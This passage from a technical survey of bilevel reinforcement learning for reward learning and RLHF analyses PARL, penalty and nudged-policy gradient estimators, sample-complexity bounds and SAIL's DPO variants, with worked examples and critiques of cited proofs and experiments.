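Doubling the number of reward updates halves the bound on the average squared gradient. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where the full gradient is zero, which may be only a local optimum or a saddle point. The paper calls this a sample-complexity bound, but the bound doesn't include the number of episodes the estimates require. For this reason, the comparison table in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) lists no sample-complexity result for PARL.

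Besides bounded rewards and smooth policies, the proof relies on four assumptions, and practical neural policies are likely to violate all of them.

Implicit differentiation assumes that the policy has a unique optimum, but neural networks have many sets of weights that produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections doesn't change the output. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a tabular or softmax policy gives uniqueness, but even a simple softmax policy can have many equivalent optima. If the two-action policy has a separate parameter for each action, adding the same number to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Hessian at $\phi = 1$ then has eigenvalues (curvatures along its principal directions) of 0 and −0.393, so it has no inverse. This redundancy is fairly harmless, because a solver can ignore directions that don't affect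 behaviour. Ties between different behaviours are more serious, because a tiny change in the reward can make the policy jump from one to the other. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that must obey constraints, where a change in which constraints bind can also prevent implicit differentiation.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the squared length of the policy gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current objective and its maximum, so training can stall only at a global optimum. In a one-click shop with a reward of 1 for the right item and no penalty, a policy that buys the right item with probability $p$ has a squared gradient of $p^2(1-p)^2$ and a gap of $1-p$, so their ratio is $p^2(1-p)$. The ratio is 0.125 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.01.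 It approaches 0 as $p$ does, so no positive constant works for every policy. Yang and colleagues make this objection in general terms, noting that researchers have established only a non-uniform version of the condition for reinforcement learning, in which the multiple depends on the policy.

The Hessian's eigenvalues must be bounded away from zero, which means it must have some minimum curvature in every direction, whatever the policy. In the two-action example, the curvature at the optimum is $\beta p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the policy becomes certain of its choice. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.197 at $\phi = 1$ but only 0.000045 at $\phi = 10$. The paper defends the assumption for softmax policies in an appendix, but its argument uses the incomplete Hessian. With the missing term restored, the curvature in the one-click shop example is exactly zero when the policy buys each item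 half the time.

*Exact derivative oracles.* The proof assumes that the algorithm has the true gradient, Hessian and mixed derivative, with no sampling error. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this and say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to estimates from samples. This is in principle the easiest of the four assumptions to relax, because more episodes reduce the error. But when the Hessian is nearly flat, inverting it makes the errors much larger, as in the example with $\beta = 0.25$.

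A KL penalty or a bonus for randomness would help with the first three. Yang and colleagues show that with such a bonus, when the policy is a table of probabilities for a finite set of states, the best response is unique and varies smoothly with the reward. Their argument doesn't need the PL condition or an invertible Hessian, but it doesn't carry over directly to the weights of a neural network.

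### The robot experiments of 2023–24

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, on three simulated robot tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm opens a door or presses a button whose position varies. A program replaced the human judge and compared trajectories by their true reward, with some mistakes and randomness added to make it more humanlike.

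The baselines were PEBBLE, a 2021 system that makes alternating updates, and PEBBLE with SURF, an extension that generates extra training data for the reward model. Another agent, the oracle, trained on the true reward. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL earned higher returns than both baselines and came close to the oracle's returns sooner. The paper reports that A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples. After half a million environment steps on DoorOpen, the A-PARL agent opened the door, while the PEBBLE agent got stuck.

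These are substantial gains, but "up to 63%" describes the best case, and the text gives no figure for each task. The comparison with SURF is also weaker than it looks, because Chakraborty and colleagues limited how much extra data SURF could generate. They did this to make the comparison fair, and they say that more data could improve SURF's results significantly.

It is also unclear how closely the experiments followed the formula. The policies used hidden layers of up to 1,024 units. The weight matrix between two such layers has about a million entries, and its Hessian would have about a trillion, so some approximation was unavoidable. The appendix mentions TorchOpt and BOML, which are libraries for differentiating through training, and "first-order approximate algorithms". It does not specify which approximation produced the results, how much of the response term that approximation kept,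 or how many policy steps preceded each reward update. The policies also trained with soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards randomness and reuses old experience, whereas the theory describes plain policy-gradient steps without a bonus for randomness.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the improvement over PEBBLE to accounting for the policy's effect on the data. They don't report a run with only the response term switched off, so the improvement could come partly from other implementation differences.

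## Estimating the omitted part without second derivatives

Implicit differentiation needs the Hessian of the policy's objective, which for a language model is too large to store and slow to multiply by a vector. Several newer methods obtain the response term from first derivatives alone. Most train a second policy with a small amount of the reward model's loss added to its objective, then measure how its behaviour differs from the ordinary policy's.

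### A second policy with a slightly different objective

The best-response policy $\theta^*$ maximises the inner objective $V(\phi,\theta)$. Let a second policy, $\theta_c$, maximise

$$V(\phi,\theta) - c\, f(\phi,\theta),$$

where $f$ is the outer loss and $c$ is a small positive number. This *nudged policy* gives up a little reward in order to produce trajectories with a lower loss. Its gradient is zero at its own optimum, so $\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta_c) = c\,\nabla_\theta f(\phi,\theta_c)$. Since $\nabla_\theta V$ is zero at $\theta^*$, and the two policies are close together, a first-order expansion gives

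$$\frac{\theta_c - \theta^*}{c} \approx \big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big]^{-1}\nabla_\theta f.$$

The right-hand side is the vector $v$ that implicit differentiation has to find with an iterative solver. Here, ordinary policy training finds it. The remaining step is to multiply $v$ by the mixed second derivative, and a difference of first derivatives does that too:

$$-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V\big)^\top v \approx \frac{\nabla_\phi V(\phi,\theta^*) - \nabla_\phi V(\phi,\theta_c)}{c}.$$

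The KL penalty does not contain $\phi$, so $\nabla_\phi V$ is just the average derivative of the reward over the policy's trajectories. The response term is therefore

$$J^\top\nabla_\theta f \approx \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\theta^*}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\theta_c}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\big]\Big).$$

Gradient descent subtracts this from $\phi$, which raises the reward for what the nudged policy does and lowers it for what the ordinary policy does. The best response to the updated reward then moves towards the trajectories with the lower loss.

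A quadratic example shows how accurate the estimate is. Let $V = \phi\theta - \theta^2$ and $f = \tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. The best response is $\phi/2$, so at $\phi = 1$ the policy parameter is 0.5 and the exact gradient of the outer objective is −0.75. This gradient consists entirely of the response term, because $f$ does not contain $\phi$. The nudged policy is $\theta_c = (\phi + 2c)/(2+c)$, and $\nabla_\phi V$ is $\theta$, so the estimate is $(0.5 - \theta_c)/c$.

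| $c$ | Nudged policy $\theta_c$ | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.571 | −0.714 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.507 | −0.746 | 0.004 |

For small $c$, the error shrinks in proportion to $c$. In the earlier two-action example, the response term at $\phi = 1$ is −0.197. With $c = 0.1$, the nudged policy takes action A 75.0% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the difference divided by 0.1 gives an estimate of −0.192.

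### One objective in place of two

The same calculation can be written as a *penalty method*, which replaces the requirement that the policy be optimal with a charge for falling short:

$$F_\lambda(\phi,\theta) = f(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'}V(\phi,\theta') - V(\phi,\theta)\Big].$$

The bracket is how far the policy's reward falls below the best response's. For a fixed $\phi$, the nudged policy with $c = 1/\lambda$ minimises $F_\lambda$. By Danskin's theorem, we can differentiate the maximum in $\phi$ while holding the best response fixed. The derivative of $F_\lambda$ in $\phi$ is then the direct term, evaluated on the nudged policy's trajectories, plus the difference of averages above.

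Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) developed this approach for reinforcement learning in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*. Earlier penalty methods relied on conditions such as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which rules out suboptimal policies with a zero gradient. Shen et al. instead prove that a weaker property holds when the policy is a table of action probabilities for a finite set of states, and show that this property is enough.

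Their analysis shows that if the outer loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, $\lambda = 200$ guarantees that the policy in an exact minimiser of the penalised problem achieves a reward within 0.01 of the best possible. Shrinking that gap tenfold requires a $\lambda$ ten times larger. They also propose a *Bellman penalty*, which compares the policy's action probabilities in each state with the optimal ones, using the long-run values of the actions under the optimal policy. With this penalty, the required $\lambda$ grows only with the square root of the accuracy, although the two penalties measure the gap differently. A large $\lambda$ slows optimisation because the step size has to shrink roughly in proportion to it.

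Each round of their algorithm, PBRL, has three steps:

1. Train one policy until it is nearly optimal for the current reward model.
2. Compare its average reward-derivative with that of a second policy.
3. Take one gradient step on $F_\lambda$, changing the reward model and the second policy together.

Shen and colleagues tested PBRL on three Atari games, using preferences generated from the true game score. In Seaquest, PBRL trained more steadily than the alternating system of Christiano and colleagues and reached a similar final score. In BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, it scored higher than that system and came close to an agent trained on the true score. The results are learning curves for only three games, so they support the method only modestly.

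Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the response term, though it doesn't involve reward learning. In ten randomly generated games with 100 states, a leader chose a policy and a follower responded to it. Leaders that accounted for the follower's response earned more than leaders that followed the gradient of their own return with the follower held fixed.

### Updating everything in one loop

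PBRL still has to solve a reinforcement learning problem before every reward update. Zeng and colleagues remove that inner loop in their 2026 paper. Their algorithm is an *actor-critic* method, in which a critic estimates how much reward the policy (the actor) will collect from each state. It keeps an ordinary policy, a nudged policy and a critic for each, and in every round it

1. takes one step in the environment with each policy,
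2. updates the reward model with the direct term plus the difference between the two observed reward-derivatives, divided by $c$,
3. updates both policies and both critics.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so the reward model changes more and more slowly relative to the policies. The policies can then stay close to their moving optima. The value of $c$ also shrinks, but slowly. In the version with a fixed bonus for randomness, it falls by a factor of ten over the first million rounds.

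That version needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples to bring the expected squared gradient down to $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes eight times as many. Another version gradually removes the bonus to solve the original problem, in which several policies may be optimal. It converges to a stationary point defined by the most random of these optimal policies. This is the first such guarantee for the problem without regularisation, but it needs about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ samples, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 1,024 times as many.

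Both proofs assume that the policy's Hessian is invertible for every policy, even though the algorithm never computes the Hessian. As with A-PARL, this assumption is false for tabular softmax policies, which have redundant parameters and can have zero curvature even when those parameters are removed.

### The language-model experiment

Zeng and colleagues also used their method to train a small language model to write tweets with positive sentiment. The language model and the reward model were both four-layer transformers. In place of a human judge, a rule-based program scored each text between −1 and 1, and the text with the higher score won the comparison. There were three baselines:

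- *Partial SGD* makes alternating updates, following only the direct term after each new pair of texts.
- *Standard RLHF* fits the reward model to texts from the initial language model, then freezes it.
- *Finite differences* perturbs the reward model, retrains the policy and measures the change.

The proposed method produced more positive text than all three. The paper shows this in a single chart without final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The comparison with partial SGD is still the most relevant test so far for language models, because both methods refresh their data constantly and the main difference is the response term. It isn't perfectly controlled, since the proposed method also trains a second policy. The chart plots sentiment, not the preference loss that the method minimises. The experiment also used no regularisation, so the best response may not vary smoothly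 with the reward. Each tweet is a single answer, so the experiment doesn't directly test many-turn tasks.

A smaller experiment used a 10 × 10 grid, where the outer objective could be computed exactly. The upper level placed a goal on the grid, and an agent learned to reach it. Partial SGD settled at a worse value of the objective than the proposed method, as theory predicts when the direct term and the full gradient point in different directions.

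### Using the formula for the optimal policy

A different way to avoid the Hessian needs no second policy. With a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness, the optimal policy is a *Boltzmann policy*, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value. As in the earlier discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, $\beta$ times an action's log-probability relative to the reference policy equals the value of taking the action minus the value of the situation beforehand. Differentiating both sides in $\phi$ gives

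$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a\mid h) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(W(h,a) - U(h)\big).$$

Here $W(h,a)$ is the expected sum of reward-derivatives from this action to the end of the episode, and $U(h)$ is the average of $W$ over the actions the policy might take. By Danskin's theorem, the derivatives of the optimal values contain no term for the policy's own adjustment. We can substitute this expression into the trajectory form of the response term, which multiplies each pair's loss by the sum of these derivatives over all turns.

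In the two-action example with $\beta = 1$ and $\phi = 1$, $W$ is 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and $U$ is 0.731. Only action B has a nonzero loss. Its probability is 0.269 and its derivative is −0.731, and the product of the two is −0.197, as before.

Yang and colleagues base their full-gradient method, SoBiRL, on this formula. They work with finite sets of states and actions, and find the derivatives of the optimal values by differentiating the equation that links each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it. With discounted rewards, the differentiated equation has exactly one solution. The sample-based version of SoBiRL needs about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ samples.

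A neural network usually can't represent the Boltzmann policy exactly. In a July 2026 paper, Saxena and colleagues extend the formula to that case with an algorithm called AHO. It learns $W$ and $U$ the way a critic learns values, but with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. The estimated gradient then has an error that more data will not remove, and its size depends on how far the trained policy is from a Boltzmann policy. AHO's sample complexity is about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to this fixed error.

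AHO may be hard to scale to large reward models. $W$ and $U$ have one component for each reward parameter, so a network that predicted them for a seven-billion-parameter reward model would need seven billion outputs. Saxena and co-authors used reward networks with about 130,000 parameters each.

They tested AHO on two simulated robots, one learning to walk and the other to run, with 500 preference labels per run and five random seeds. AHO earned higher returns than the penalty method from *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Since both methods include a response term, the experiment compares two ways of estimating it and doesn't show whether including it helps. The formula divides the response term by $\beta$, which they set to 100, so the term may have had little influence on the reward updates.

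### Paired policies and shared trajectories

In two-policy methods, a large $c$ makes the estimate inaccurate, as in the quadratic example, while a small $c$ makes it noisy. When $c$ is small, the two policies are nearly identical, so the method divides a tiny difference between two noisy averages by a tiny number.

The November 2026 paper by Gaur and colleagues avoids this trade-off by estimating both averages from the same set of trajectories, weighting each one by how likely each policy is to produce it. If the nudged policy would produce a trajectory 2.6% more often than the ordinary one, that trajectory counts 1.026 times in the nudged policy's average. As $c$ shrinks, the two policies converge and the weights approach 1. Each trajectory's contribution to the difference then shrinks in proportion to $c$, so the noise stays about the same after dividing by $c$.

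The table shows how much this helps in the two-action example. It gives the standard error of the estimated response term, whose true value is −0.197. The independent estimate uses 10,000 episodes from each policy, and the shared estimate uses 10,000 from the ordinary policy only.

| $c$ | Estimate without noise | Standard error, independent episodes | Standard error, shared episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
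| 0.1 | −0.192 | 0.06 | 0.0012 |
| 0.01 | −0.196 | 0.63 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | −0.197 | 6.3 | 0.0012 |

Sharing doesn't remove the noise from long episodes. The weight of a trajectory is a product over all its turns. As $c$ approaches zero, the shared estimate becomes an ordinary score-function estimate, whose variance grows with the number of turns.

The critics need similar treatment because dividing their difference by a small $c$ magnifies their errors. If one critic's estimate is 0.05 too high and the other's is 0.05 too low, their difference is off by 0.1. That error becomes 1 after division by $c = 0.1$ and 10 after division by $c = 0.01$. The algorithm therefore trains the critics as a pair, with one set of parameters for the ordinary policy's critic and another for the difference between the two critics, already divided by $c$. Under the paper's assumptions, the remaining error in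 the difference is proportional to $c$, so the error after division does not grow as $c$ shrinks.

Both policies start at the reference policy. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Hold the reward model, policies and critics fixed, and estimate both policy gradients from shared trajectories, with separate preference pairs for the gradient of the outer loss.
2. Move each policy a short way along its gradient, with a KL cost that discourages large changes.
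3. Subtract one new policy's parameters from the other's and divide by $c$, to update the estimate of $v$.
4. Estimate the full gradient from the difference in reward-derivatives and from fresh preference pairs, and take one step on the reward model.
5. Update both critics on the same environment steps.
6. Check that both policies are still close to the reference policy, and stop if they are not.

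If training finishes, the algorithm returns the reward model from a randomly chosen round. If a check fails, it returns the initial reward model. The paper proves that such a failure is unlikely under its conditions.

Gaur and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a problem with a continuous state and two actions, where they could calculate the true gradient. Over ten seeds, the average squared gradient fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, as the theory predicts. On a simulated walking robot, a version of the algorithm earned higher average returns over five seeds than an adapted version of the 2025 method.

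### Comparing the sample bounds

Theorists compare these algorithms by *sample complexity*, the number of environment samples needed to guarantee an expected squared gradient norm of about $\varepsilon$. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | States and actions | Main condition on policy training | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, SoBiRL | Finite | Bonus for randomness | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ |
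| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Continuous | PL condition | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed bonus | Finite | PL condition and invertible Hessian | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Saxena and colleagues, AHO | Continuous | PL condition and a policy close to Boltzmann | $\varepsilon^{-2}$, plus a fixed error |
| Gaur and colleagues, November 2026 | Continuous states, finite actions | Strong KL penalty and accurate critic features | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

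To make $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller, a method with an $\varepsilon^{-3}$ bound needs 1,000 times as many samples, and one with an $\varepsilon^{-2}$ bound needs 100 times as many.

The improvement comes mostly from how each method handles noise. In the 2025 method, the squared error from using a nonzero $c$ is proportional to $c^2$, so $c^2$ must be about $\varepsilon$. The sampling error with $n$ samples per round is about $1/(c^2 n)$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples per round. With about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ rounds, the total is $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples. AHO has no $c$, so $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples per round are enough. The November algorithm takes more rounds, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, but needs only a nearly constant number of samples in each because it shares trajectories.

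These bounds cannot be used to rank the methods, because they concern gradients of different objectives. SoBiRL's objective uses the single best policy in a finite table, while the November paper's uses the best policy within a small region around the reference policy. The constants also differ and may be very large, so an $\varepsilon^{-2}$ method could need more episodes than an $\varepsilon^{-3}$ method on a real task.

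The exponent may already be the best possible. The November paper cites a 2026 result by Kaiyi Ji that a broad class of first-order methods needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient samples on related bilevel problems. That result does not strictly apply to this setting.

### A counterexample to the PL condition

Three of the five bounds in the table assume a form of the PL condition. Gaur and colleagues give two examples of smooth policies that violate it.

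Their first example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The policy takes the better action with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\sin\theta$, which ranges from 25% to 75%. At $\theta = -\pi/2$ the gradient is zero, but the policy takes the better action only 25% of the time, so the PL condition fails.

That point is the worst policy in the class, and any small disturbance would let training move away from it. The second example is a true trap. The policy takes the better action with probability

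$$p(\theta) = \frac12 + \frac{\cos\theta + \tfrac12\cos 2\theta}{6}.$$

At $\theta = \pi$ this probability is 5/12, or about 42%, and any small change in $\theta$ lowers it. With a KL penalty towards a reference policy that takes each action half the time, $\theta = \pi$ is a local optimum at every penalty strength, even though the reference policy is in the class, earns more reward and incurs no penalty. Regularisation therefore does not always restore the PL condition. Neural networks can have a related problem, because the policy gradient is zero for every reward in a network with at least two hidden layers and all hidden weights at zero.

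The earlier theorems assume the PL condition, so the examples don't contradict them. The examples do show that smooth, strictly positive action probabilities don't imply the condition, so anyone applying the 2025 bound or the AHO bound to a neural policy has to establish it separately. For finite tables, Zeng and colleagues' version of the condition follows if every action keeps a minimum probability and $c$ is small enough.

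Local optima also cause a practical problem for two-policy methods. If the ordinary policy gets stuck at 42% while the nudged policy reaches 62%, the small change in objective explains little of the difference in behaviour. Dividing this difference of 0.20 by $c = 0.1$ produces an error of about 2 in the estimated gradient, which grows to about 20 when $c = 0.01$.

The November algorithm guards against this with a KL penalty strong enough to leave only one optimum near the reference policy. But a strong penalty limits how much the policy can respond to the reward. In the two-action example, the response Jacobian is $1/\beta$, so a tenfold stronger penalty makes it ten times smaller. The guarantee therefore holds most easily when the policy barely responds to the reward, which is also when leaving out the response term does the least harm.

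## Removing the inner problem by writing the reward in terms of the policy

The methods so far train a policy for each reward model and then estimate how that policy would change as the reward model changes. Language models trained with a KL penalty allow a shortcut, because the best-response policy has a closed form. Solving that formula for the reward gives the reward for which a given policy is optimal. *SAIL* (Ding et al., 2024) uses this to replace the reward model and the inner problem with a single objective in the policy's parameters.

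### Reading the reward off the policy

Solving the closed form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

A response scores highly if the policy produces it more often than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy buys the right item 20% of the time, the trained policy buys it 40% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. The right item's log-ratio is $\log 2 = 0.69$ and the wrong item's is $\log 0.75 = -0.29$. The difference of 0.98 matches, up to rounding, the one-point reward gap that leads to a policy buying the right item 40% of the time.

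The constant $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation to evaluate, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation to derive *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

SAIL makes the same substitution, but the responses come from the current policy. Let

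$$F_\theta(y^+,y^-) = \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

be the log of the probability that the model gives to the judge's verdict. SAIL maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta(y^+,y^-)\big].$$

This is the outer objective with its sign reversed and the reward written in terms of $\theta$. The best response to the reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\pi_\theta$ itself, so the response Jacobian is the identity matrix. Computing the gradient therefore doesn't require inverting a Hessian or training a second policy.

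### The gradient

Since $\theta$ determines both the scores and the responses, the gradient again has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[F_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta F_\theta$ is the direct term, which is the usual DPO gradient. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The other term, the response term, makes *both* responses in a pair less likely if the model predicted the verdict worse than average.

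For example, suppose there are two actions, A and B, which the reference policy takes equally often. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time. The model's predicted preference for A then equals the probability $p$ with which it takes A. With fresh pairs and only the DPO term, training settles at $p = 0.8$, where the prediction matches the judge and the average loss is 0.631. With both terms, it settles at about $p = 0.72$, where the average loss is 0.622.

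The prediction is now less accurate, but the policy produces more pairs that contain both actions. Pairs of identical actions, which always have a loss of 0.693 because the model can only guess, fall from 68% of the total to 60%. Ding and colleagues describe this effect as encouraging the policy to generate responses as diverse as possible.

The response term is also noisy, especially early in training. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so $F_\theta$ is $-\log 2$ for every pair and the true response term is zero. An estimate from a finite batch is not zero unless the average of $F_\theta$ is subtracted first, which the published formula does not do.

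### When the model labels its own pairs

New responses need new labels, which cost money. Ding and colleagues therefore also let the model act as the judge. The probability of a verdict becomes a mixture,

$$q_\theta = \lambda\, p_\theta + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{off}},$$

where $p_\theta = e^{F_\theta}$ is the model's own prediction, $p_{\text{off}}$ is the preference estimated from the original labelled data, and $\lambda$ is the weight on self-labelling. The labels now depend on $\theta$ too, which adds a third term to the gradient:

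$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\,\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big],$$

with the verdicts in this average drawn from $p_\theta$. Since $F_\theta$ is negative, this term lowers the probability of whichever verdict came up, and lowers it most when the verdict was unlikely. Averaged over both possible verdicts, it makes the model more confident in the preference it already has.

If the model supplies every label ($\lambda = 1$), the whole objective becomes

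$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p_\theta\log p_\theta + (1-p_\theta)\log(1-p_\theta)\big],$$

which is minus the average entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predicted preferences. The entropy is 0.693 for a 50% prediction and 0.325 for a 90% prediction, and it is also 0.325 for a 10% prediction. The objective therefore rises whenever the model becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. At the start of training every prediction is 50%, the objective is at its minimum and the expected gradient is zero, so chance would decide which preferences the model came to hold.

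Only the offline labels tie this objective to human judgement. If people prefer one response to another 70% of the time and $\lambda = 0.3$, the objective is highest when the model predicts about 79% for that pair. If people are evenly split, the objective is still highest at 50% as long as $\lambda$ is below one half. Above that, it is highest when the model predicts a preference for one of the two responses, and with $\lambda = 0.7$ that prediction is 92% for either one.

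Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, take the opposite approach by penalizing confident predictions. They assume that an adversary may shift each preference probability by up to $\rho$. The worst-case loss is then exactly SAIL's loss plus $\rho\beta$ times the average absolute gap between the two log-ratios.

In their test on a synthetic problem with 12 responses per prompt, the loss under the correct preferences was 0.6923 with plain SAIL and 0.6931 with the penalty. The reference policy's loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.6931, so the penalised policy had learned almost nothing beyond it. The penalty did lower the worst-case loss, from 0.6960 to 0.6932, but an untrained policy would also have done better than plain SAIL in that case.

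### The 2024 results

Ding and colleagues tested three variants that mix new material into ordinary DPO training. All three take their prompts from the dataset, but they differ in where the responses and labels come from.

| Variant | Responses | Labels | Added gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | The model itself | Self-labelling term |
| DPP | Current policy | The model itself | Response term and self-labelling term |
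| DPR | Current policy | A separate, fixed reward model | Response term |

Each variant has a mixing weight, which is the share of training examples that come from the new source, and a coefficient that scales the added gradient. Ding and colleagues tested a range of values for both on Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small model, with 10,000 comparisons about helpfulness and safety. The table gives the best result for each variant relative to DPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's response better than the dataset's preferred one.

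| Variant | Mixing weight | Coefficient | Win rate | Reward-model score | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 0.4 | 0.2 | +3.9 points | +0.5 | 12% |
| DPP | 0.3 | 0.2 | +11.6 points | +3.6 | 86% |
| DPR | 0.3 | 0.3 | +11.4 points | +6.3 | 189% |

Most of the extra time went to generating responses and, for DPR, scoring them with a seven-billion-parameter reward model. With DPP, a mixing weight above 0.3 or a coefficient above 0.4 could destabilize training and reduce performance.

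They then used these settings on two larger models with a general instruction-following dataset. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-round questions that GPT-4 Turbo marks out of ten.

| Training | Phi-3 3.8B, win rate | Phi-3 3.8B, MT-Bench | Llama-3 8B, win rate | Llama-3 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
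| DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

The variants with new responses clearly beat DPO on win rate, although DPR scored slightly lower than DPO on MT-Bench for Phi-3. DDP was inconsistent, and its win rate on Llama-3 was lower than DPO's, although the paper concludes that all three variants beat DPO. The results are for small models from 2024, and the tables don't show the spread between runs.

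### Added gradient or fresh data?

DPP and DPR trained on the current policy's responses and also added the response term, so the fresh responses alone may explain much of the gain. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distribution of responses affects what DPO learns and how quickly it converges, and that more frequent high-quality responses give a stronger gradient.

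The right control is a run with the same mixing weight and labels but a coefficient of zero. The sweep on Qwen comes close because it varied the coefficient separately from the mixing weight, and its results suggest that a small coefficient works better than a large one. But the tables compare only the best settings with DPO on the original dataset, so they don't show how much of the 11-point gains came from the new responses and how much from the added gradient. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects new responses without the extra term, but Ding and colleagues excluded it as a main baseline because of its cost.

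The best coefficients were also 0.2 and 0.3, whereas the full gradient of the stated objective has a coefficient of 1. So even if the added term helped, it worked best in the experiments at a fraction of its full weight.

The demonstration code in the paper's appendix divides the response term by the log-probability of the response, which is always negative, so the term's sign is reversed. For a response with a log-probability of −200 in a pair with $F_\theta = -0.69$, the formula lowers the response's log-probability with a weight of 0.69, while the code raises it with a weight of about 0.003. If the experiments used this code, their results don't test the response term.

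### Does the objective have a single peak?

SAIL came without a convergence proof. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to supply one in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (June 2026). They analyse log-linear policies, in which an action's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi}$ for a fixed list of features $\psi$. Training only the last layer of a language model gives roughly this kind of policy.

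SAIL's first theorem states that its objective is strongly concave near the starting policy, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction there and so has one peak. The theorem applies only when $\beta B < 0.174$, where $B$ is the distance from the starting parameters, and the features have length at most 1. Inside that region, the model never predicts a preference with more than about 59% confidence, so the guarantee would cover very little of a normal training run.

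Even this guarantee is too strong. The proof reverses the sign of one term, and with the sign corrected, the bound does not establish concavity at any radius. The theorem also fails in a two-action example where the reference policy takes action A 20% of the time, the judge prefers A to the other action 90% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The curvature at the starting point is $+0.015$, but concavity requires it to be negative. The objective curves upwards because, as A becomes more common, the policy produces more pairs that contain both actions, which are the pairs it can improve on.

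Under standard smoothness and noise assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that SAIL gets close to a point with zero gradient after about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. Li and colleagues had proved a similar result for log-linear policies in February. Neither group proves that the point reached is the best one.

The June paper's remedy is a second KL penalty, $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, called *reverse KL* because it swaps the two policies in the usual penalty. It becomes large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy often gives. For a log-linear policy, this penalty adds downward curvature in every direction that affects behaviour, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes the objective concave throughout any bounded region. This argument still holds after the sign error is corrected, but the published threshold for $\gamma$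 does not. In the two-action example, the objective is concave at the starting point only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.09. The drawback is that the penalty moves the objective's peak towards the reference policy.

The algorithm also doesn't match the proof, which assumes an unbiased estimate of the whole gradient. The pseudocode samples pairs and differentiates only the loss on those pairs, so a literal implementation would omit the response term and amount to DPO on fresh data, plus a penalty.

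The penalty improved results in the experiments. On four simulated robot tasks, it beat plain SAIL by 0.09 to 0.87 standard deviations. The table shows win rates for language models, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

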